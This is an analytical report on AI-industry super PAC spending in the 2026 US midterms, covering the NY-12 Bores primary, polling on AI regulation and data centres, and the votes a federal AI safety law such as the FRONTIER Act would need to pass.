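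AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker run by the journalist Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. State races drew additional money, mainly from Meta and Google.

| Group | Main known donors | Aim | Election spending |
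|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | $37.6 million on federal races |
| Public First | Anthropic (nonprofit arm only), Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards | About $23 million in federal primaries, plus general election spending |
| Meta's and Google's groups | Meta, Google | Influence over state AI policy | Most of the $20 million or more that AI donors had put into state races by August |

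The Leading the Future figure comes from White's newsletter, Citation Needed, and the Public First figure is an estimate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Leading the Future's share was probably about $27 million.

Both networks' donors have commercial interests at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz founded an investment firm with holdings in AI companies, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Different rules in each state would raise AI companies' costs. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry argues such rules would also slow development and help China. Anthropic would have to comply with the stronger rules that Public First supports, but so would its competitors. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against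 regulation, according to public radio station WYSU (2026).

Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, and barred it from spending the money on elections. By funding public education, the gift may still free up more of the group's other money for elections. Amodei, the company's chief executive, separately gave the network $1 million.

Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states. It funds Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. In June it had $45 million in a committee called American Tech Excellence that had not yet spent anything. Google and Meta jointly back a super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Federal totals leave out this state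 spending, which is one reason published figures for "AI money" differ.

Leading the Future has also announced more money than it has reported to the FEC. Its backers promised at least $100 million when they launched it in August 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed to have raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But it reported receiving $50.3 million in 2025. By 31 March 2026 the total was $75.5 million, of which Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Those four people had supplied 99 per cent of the money. The larger figures may include unpaid pledges, or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

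The network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. If it raised the $80.8 million that Citation Needed counts, roughly $23 million went on something other than reported spending for and against candidates, such as staff, polling or issue campaigns. Those payments are difficult to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that the network's two party arms were hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The FEC has announced no ruling.

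### The Bores primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary all but decides who represents it. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 primary. Think Big, the Democratic arm of the Leading the Future network, spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, a page built from FEC filings. That was more than a fifth of the network's spending on federal races.

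Pro-safety groups spent even more supporting him. Reports of the total range from $21 million to $27 million, mostly because they count different groups.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | $9.7 million | All AI super PACs, 19 days before the vote |
| Sledge | About $13.1 million | About $8.2 million | $21.3 million | The two main networks |
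| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | All AI super PACs |

Sledge gives only the total, so the split in that row comes from subtracting Think Big's spending from it. The last row comes from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Its higher total includes groups outside Public First's network, such as Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Transformer recorded that these two groups had spent about $2.5 million by 4 June. The remaining gap of about $2 million between Sledge's and Stan's figures for Public First may come from different cut-off dates or committees that only one of them included.

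AI super PACs spent about $17 million in the final 19 days, nearly two-thirds of their total, and most of that supported Bores. Employees of AI companies also gave to him directly. Transformer's list for 4 June includes $186,000 from people at Anthropic, $73,800 from people at Google and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told supporters that evening that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies.

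Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but there is little reason to credit its advertisements. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was already the favourite. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into the race in support of Lasher and, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, was the only donor to a super PAC that supported him. Bloomberg's $10 million and the $8 million spent against Bores total $18 million, almost the same as the $19 million spent for Bores. Because the spending was so evenly matched, the race is weak evidence of what either side's money could do alone. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

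The outcome was hardly a success for Public First either, since about $15 million did not elect its best-known ally. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had at least drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

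The 12th District's representative will therefore probably vote on AI much as Bores would have. But Lasher may have other priorities and do less work on the subject than Bores, who had written an AI law and would have arrived with a reason to spend his time on it. If so, the industry benefited in a way that roll-call votes would not show.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most AI-funded advertisements do not discuss AI as an issue, according to researchers at the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry that had collected more than 175 of them by August (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to beat China. Gober won the nomination.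 In Illinois, groups funded by AI and crypto companies promised Democratic voters that their candidates would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

No published experiment or poll appears to have tested how these advertisements affect votes. They resemble other campaign advertising, so the best guide is probably the general research on it, which finds small effects in general elections and uncertain ones in primaries. Because the advertisements do not mention AI, a candidate's win or loss cannot show whether voters wanted lighter or stricter regulation.

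Super PAC names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC make it hard for voters to see where the money comes from, but the spending still drew a backlash. It became an issue in the Illinois primaries. In Utah, according to Axios, Republican Doug Fiefia publicly defied White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign and won his state Senate race in June. His victory does not show that the attacks gained him votes, but they did not keep him from winning.

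### Why the primary record looks so good

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The loser was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, whom Think Big had spent $1.43 million to support. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

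Two opposed networks cannot both owe their records to voters agreeing with them about AI. They mostly chose different races and backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Kovacevich made the same point about incumbents, who seldom lose primaries. Choosing such races inflates a spender's win rate, as the combined results for crypto and AI super PACs show. According to White's *Election results*, they got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats on the November ballot, or 91 per cent. Yet only 72 per cent of their money was on the winning side. They put small sums into many easy races and far more into the few they might lose.

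Spending on a safe seat can still make sense. The super PAC Think Big spent $1.12 million to support Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a solidly Democratic New York district. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) rates him as leaning towards the industry. Since he already leaned that way, his later votes for the industry would be poor evidence that the money had influenced him.

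### November's results

The networks largely stayed out of the contested races that decided control of Congress. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED's post-election tally, which Stan reports. WIRED concluded that the network had not had much effect on the midterms.

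South Carolina was the main exception. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, nearly half of what the network spent in the general election. White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million and Rouhandeh put it at $4.5 million, but by all three figures the network spent more on her than on any other general election candidate. One of the two super PACs, Building the Future, promotes data centres. It began advertising only in mid-October and spent all of its $2.51 million on Graham, according to Transformer. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

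The table lists the competitive races with AI super PAC money that had a declared winner by the next morning, according to White's count. Some of the money was spent in the primary.

| Race | Candidate the money helped | Spender and amount | Won in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | No |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | No |
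| Alabama District 2 | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Public First, $960,000 | No |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | No |
| North Carolina District 1 | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future, $509,000 | No |
| North Carolina District 1 | Don Davis (Democrat) | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First, $263,000 | Yes |
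| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | No |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | No |
| Colorado District 8 | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | You Can Push Back, $977,000; Public First, $600,000 | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran advertisements in favour of AI, while Guardrails Alliance wants stronger regulation. AI money helped eight Republicans in these races, one of whom won, and two Democrats, both of whom won.

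A candidate's party predicts these results better than their position on AI does. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan reports it, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own candidate in Alabama also lost.

### Did the money fail?

Plenty of people in and around the AI industry think its political spending isn't working. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that it clearly was not. The election results are weaker evidence for that view than they look, because a national swing gave Democrats control of Congress. Republicans who got no help from AI super PACs also lost close races. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists Zach Nunn in Iowa, Mike Lawler in New York and Michael Whatley in North Carolina, who had received only direct contributions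 from industry donors. Leading the Future could have added a point to Graham's vote even though she lost.

Like the crypto super PACs, the network may have spent most on races its candidates were at risk of losing. Rouhandeh describes the industry as desperate to keep its allies in an increasingly hostile climate.

The other explanation is backlash, which would mean that the spending did harm. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races, and on the same day voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's nickname suggests that Andrews saw the industry's support as a weakness to exploit. But a candidate can be vulnerable over data centres without any super PAC support, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of the money. A useful test would compare Republicans who got AI money with similar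 ones who did not, after allowing for each district's usual vote, but with only eight Republicans in the table, the result would be very imprecise.

The opposite claim, that the money worked, depends mainly on results in the primaries. Leading the Future will have allies in the next Congress, but most of them would have been there without it. Its legislative goal, federal preemption of state AI laws, is also further away. Congress had rejected preemption several times before the midterms, and every senator from the party that won both chambers opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. The absence of a federal safety law is some evidence that the spending worked, but the President's opposition and party leaders' control of the agenda explain it at least as well.

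Some of the smaller sums may have been better investments. Citation Needed found that AI industry donors had contributed $108,887 to support House Speaker Mike Johnson, $104,300 to support the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and $96,000 to support his deputy, Katherine Clark. Together, these contributions were less than 4 per cent of what Think Big spent against Bores. All three politicians were in safe seats and won, and Jeffries is now the likely next Speaker, with the power to decide which AI bills get a vote. The contributions might make it easier to get a meeting with him, but they are not evidence of what he will do with a bill, and a Democratic leader would hear from AI companies anyway.

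### Legislators the super PACs never attacked

Kovacevich sees the spending partly as a message to other politicians. He thinks Leading the Future is warning them that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First is promising support to those who lead on regulation. Citation Needed's July breakdown of Leading the Future's spending fits the first part, because a warning needs only one well-publicised example. The network had spent $16.5 million supporting candidates of both parties, nothing opposing Republicans, and $8 million opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores.

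Spending by a rival super PAC weakens the threat of attack ads. The House member in the earlier invented example voted no because the risk of an attack would lose her 0.5 points, while a yes vote would gain her only 0.2. If a friendly super PAC could undo more than 60 per cent of the damage, she would vote yes. But Bores lost even though he got more than two dollars of support for every dollar of attack, so a member may doubt that the protection works. She may also not want to become the subject of a fight between two AI companies.

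Leading the Future has $20 million left, which would pay for only two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Fairshake (the crypto industry's super PAC) and its allies have more than four times as much.

Legislators have shown no public sign of retreat on AI regulation since June. All six House members behind the Great American AI Act draft signed on to the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. Illinois enacted its safety law in July, although AI super PACs had spent heavily in the state's March primaries, and about half of House Democrats asked for a vote on AI safeguards in September. But most of these legislators had already chosen a side, and the alarm over AI that summer could have outweighed any fear of the industry.

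The members most likely to respond to a threat are those who were considering a bill and quietly dropped the idea. They leave no record, but researchers could look for them indirectly by collecting every AI bill from the year before and the year after 23 June 2026 and comparing members who face a serious primary or a close general election with those who are retiring or safe. If the Bores race frightened legislators, sponsorship of AI safety bills should have grown more slowly among members facing a serious contest. The comparison would need to treat Democrats and Republicans separately, because the President's opposition to regulation gives Republicans a separate reason not to sponsor these bills.

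## How much do voters care about AI?

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but hardly any call AI the country's most important problem, and there is little evidence that views on AI regulation changed many votes in 2026. Data centres, however, were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, and in November voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This opposition probably would not help pass a law on the safety of advanced models.

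Arguments about public opinion on AI often confuse support for regulation with how highly people prioritize it or how much it affects their vote. Legislators have the most reason to worry about the effect on votes, which is the hardest to measure in polls.

### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. When asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 65 per cent chose "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast".

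The trend since 2024 is hard to measure because pollsters have asked different questions. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58 per cent said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21 per cent said it had gone too far. Annenberg's 65 per cent suggests a modest rise. Annenberg offered a middle answer, which should have lowered its figure, so support has probably not fallen. In a Fox News poll, 63 per cent of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023.

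None of these questions mentioned a drawback of regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have positive effects on medical research, according to the Miami Herald. Support for a law might therefore drop if its opponents persuaded people that it would delay new treatments.

### AI as an unprompted concern

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Between January and July 2026, the share naming the advancement of computers or technology peaked at 1 per cent in April (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports 1 per cent in August and again in September, the month of the AI researchers' warnings. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership.

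People could name several problems, and the July answers add up to 133 per cent, so they did not have to choose between AI and another concern. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other headings. But only 1 per cent named unemployment in July, so it cannot have counted many fears of losing jobs to AI there.

The most useful evidence on question wording comes from the Pew Research Center report *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). In July, Pew asked 3,554 adults which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates in their district to talk about. Half answered in their own words, and half chose from a list.

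| Issue | In their own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

Healthcare scored almost five times as high when it was on the list. AI would probably have scored above 2 per cent if Pew had listed it too, so polls that list AI can make it look much more important than polls that don't.

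Voters appear even more concerned about AI when a poll asks about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 40 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent said very urgent. In Gallup's poll that month, under 1 per cent named computers or technology as the top problem. Both results can be accurate, because people may think an issue is urgent when a pollster raises it but give it little thought otherwise.

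AI ranks low with voters even though many of them hear a lot about it. In a June poll by the communications firm Narrative Strategies, 48 per cent of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 per cent for healthcare costs. Yet in an open-ended Pew question, twice as many people named healthcare as named technology or AI.

### Which risks worry people?

Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Far fewer worry about their own. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Polls disagree on whether the young are more worried. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, while a CBS News poll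 in May found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

**Children and privacy.** The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a poll in which 81 per cent of likely voters agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. Nearly three in five opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in general. Mentioning children seems to add about 20 points, though the two questions may differ in other ways. Because the first question combined children's safety with privacy, it doesn't measure concern about privacy alone.

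In Pew's July survey, 56 per cent of adults were very concerned about petrol prices, 54 per cent about the price of electricity and 49 per cent about the role of AI in the economy. The survey prompted respondents with each issue, but the results suggest that concern about AI can come close to concern about household bills when people consider them side by side.

**Severe risks.** In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, ran a poll about tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose a careful approach that prevented the release of such tools over moving as fast as possible, according to Public Citizen (2026). Few people would oppose keeping such tools from terrorists, so the result reflects the question's wording more than support for any particular bill.

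### Data centres on the ballot

The November measures concerned data centre construction, not AI models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, which would restrict construction in different ways. Data centres won only one of the votes, according to Bloomberg and Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

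*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is, because it counts places rather than voters. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But opposition had been growing elsewhere too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44 per cent of the public supported building data centres and 42 per cent opposed it. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that by the spring of 2026, Ohio voters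 opposed having one near them by 55 to 27 per cent. Opponents led by 47 to 24 per cent in California and by 51 to 30 per cent in South Dakota.

### Did AI change how people voted?

Data centres probably changed some votes, but nobody has measured how many. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities nationally and in every closely fought Senate state opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

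A voter can call several issues "major factors" and still vote for the same party as always. Economic issues hurt the President's party most, according to CBS News (2026). Many people who were angry about electricity bills would have been angry about other prices too. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election poll.

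Winning candidates thought the subject was worth raising. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Both are Democrats who won in a very good year for their party, so their victories are weak evidence that the issue helped them.

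There is even less evidence about AI regulation. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a poll in which 81 per cent of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The pollsters raised the subject themselves, combined regulation with job protection, and did not ask voters to give anything up in return.

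A small group of committed voters could matter in a close race. Suppose 2 per cent of a district's voters care most about AI, as in Pew's open question, and a quarter of them would switch parties over it. If all of these switchers, 0.5 per cent of the electorate, moved in the same direction, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. No poll has shown that a quarter would switch.

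### From data centres to safety laws

Anger about data centres may not turn into pressure for AI safety legislation, because a law requiring safety plans and incident reports would do nothing about noise, land use or power bills. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), a Harvard blog post, reports that people's support for a nearby data centre depends most on whether they think it would make their community a better place to live.

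Politicians have also treated data centres and AI safeguards as separate subjects. In September, House leaders planned a vote on data centres and electricity prices but none on safeguards. A member worried about angry constituents could vote for a bill like that and feel no need to support audits of AI models.

Some anger about data centres may carry over to AI safety, since many of the same companies build the models and the data centres, and a candidate can attack them for both. But safety laws already have majority support, so more support would change little. Supporters lack voters who would punish a legislator for voting no. An experiment could test whether data centres create such voters by showing news about a local project to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone how much a candidate's vote on AI safety would affect their choice.

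### Differences between the parties

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Daniller and colleagues report that 22 per cent of people Pew surveyed agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither. On each of the survey's 11 other issues, no more than 33 per cent chose neither party.

Democrats are somewhat more pessimistic about AI than Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 45 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The gap between age groups was larger, with 53 per cent of people under 30 and 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over expecting a negative effect. The parties differed more on whether AI would make government more effective, which 32 per cent of Republicans and 17 per cent of Democrats expected. That may partly reflect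 who was running the government at the time.

The partisan gap on data centres depends on the poll. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* cites a Politico survey in which 53 per cent of Kamala Harris voters opposed one within three miles of their home, compared with 33 per cent of Trump voters. The November exit poll found that most Republicans were opposed. Opposition may have grown between the two polls, or the exit poll may have made it harder to give a neutral answer.

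### Who pays for the poll

Independent polls can find more support for caution on AI than campaigners' polls do. In December 2025 Fox News found that 80 per cent of voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI and 20 per cent preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The AI Policy Institute had found slightly less support for caution with its question about terrorists.

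The sponsor matters more in the choice of questions. Public Citizen reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, which is a strong argument against preemption. The same Fox News poll gave respondents more choices for who should oversee AI. The technology industry got 28 per cent, state governments 26, Congress 24 and the President 11. Congress and the President together got 35 per cent, more than the states. Opponents of preemption could accurately cite the first result, and supporters the second. Polls on California's SB 1047 had also differed depending on who paid for them.

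A large sample does not correct for a slanted question. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes a February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. That margin covers only random variation in who was sampled, not the effect of question wording, which was often 20 points or more in the comparisons above.

Legislators act on what their offices believe about voters, whatever the polls show. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 per cent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. An office that believed this had little reason to spend time on an AI bill. The election has given staff good reason to revise their view of data centres, but much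 less reason to think that their member would lose a seat by voting against safety rules.

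## What stands between a federal AI safety law and passage?

A federal AI safety law would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate and then President Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January their leaders can schedule the votes that Republican leaders refused to hold in September. But neither chamber has held a roll-call vote on binding safety duties for AI developers, so nobody knows how many Republicans would support them.

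### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, at least 87 more than Republicans, with two races undecided (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will also hold 56 Senate seats, including those of two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and Republicans will hold 44.

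The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Pass the House under suspension of the rules | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

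If Democrats win both undecided House races, the number of House Republicans needed falls from 30 to 28. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. With five Democratic senators opposed, for example, supporters would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

A bill could pass the House without any Republican votes even if 42 Democrats voted no. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. With a margin this wide, a dozen House Democrats who dislike an AI bill will have much less bargaining power than a dozen Republicans had in 2025.

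Senate Democrats could avoid the 60-vote threshold by using a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do with a ban on state AI laws in 2025. But a requirement to publish a safety plan would be very unlikely to meet the rules for budget bills, and the President could still veto the bill.

### The President's position

Trump will be President for all of the new Congress, which sits until January 2029, unless he leaves office early. On 14 September 2026 he dismissed calls for new rules, claiming that the industry was already regulated and that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

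Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a process in which companies can choose to have the government review the national security risks of their advanced AI systems before release (Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*). On 29 September he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord on internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Republicans can now argue that a law is unnecessary, but companies that have agreed to outside reviews will find it harder to argue that reviews are unworkable.

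None of this commits Trump to vetoing a particular bill. He has wanted to override state AI laws since at least 2025, and he might accept some safety rules in exchange.

### Which Republicans might vote yes?

Past votes on AI are a poor guide to whether Congress would pass a federal safety law. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 was against preempting state AI laws, not for federal regulation. The Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously, but it had Trump's support and cost large companies little.

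Sponsorship is a better guide to who might support a law, though the numbers are small. Three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 bill on audits and transparency, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-led a separate bill on shutting models down. In the Senate, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar on another. Hawley, Cruz and Thune would be three of the four Republicans needed to end debate, but the Klobuchar talks produced a draft that overrode state laws, which some Democrats might vote against.

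Overriding a veto would be much harder. In January 2026 the House tried to override Trump's veto of a bill on a Colorado water pipeline, which Congress had passed without recorded opposition. The vote was 248 to 177 in favor, short of the required two-thirds, with 35 of the 212 Republicans who voted supporting the override. At that rate, 29 of the 175 Republicans in the new House would vote to override, one fewer than the 30 needed. The actual number would probably be lower, because the Republicans who lost in November mostly held competitive seats, where members have more reason to distance themselves from the President.

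Republicans have defied Trump in larger numbers on national security. Most House Republicans voted for the TikTok law in 2024 against his wishes, but he was out of office and could not veto it. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the website liability law. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Cruz and Hawley voted to sustain it, so even Republicans with a strong interest in technology policy may side with Trump in a confrontation.

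### What the pending proposals would require

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January. The most detailed of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its July text divides developers into tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

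| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
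| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Give a government-licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

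The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and transparency about catastrophic risks. The targets were the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, so the federal rules would be a minimum standard. Sponsors who want to attract Republicans could return to the July wording.

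Moran and Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to act in an emergency, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). That conflicts with the July FRONTIER Act, which makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to choose one department or divide the power between them.

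John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI in a letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also asked for a "day-one plan" covering outside evaluation of models and risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. The committee could investigate developers and recommend laws, but it would not itself impose duties on them. The Senate could create it without the House or the President, but opponents could force supporters to find 60 votes.

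Van Hollen had released his own plan by 23 November. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that it includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, tighter export controls and a joint committee of Congress. He also said that the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the antitrust bill that Schumer never scheduled in 2022, deserved full consideration in the Senate. The leadership race gave individual Democratic senators unusual influence over the agenda, because the candidates needed their votes. Candidates can easily drop such promises afterwards, though, and Van Hollen may have held these views already.

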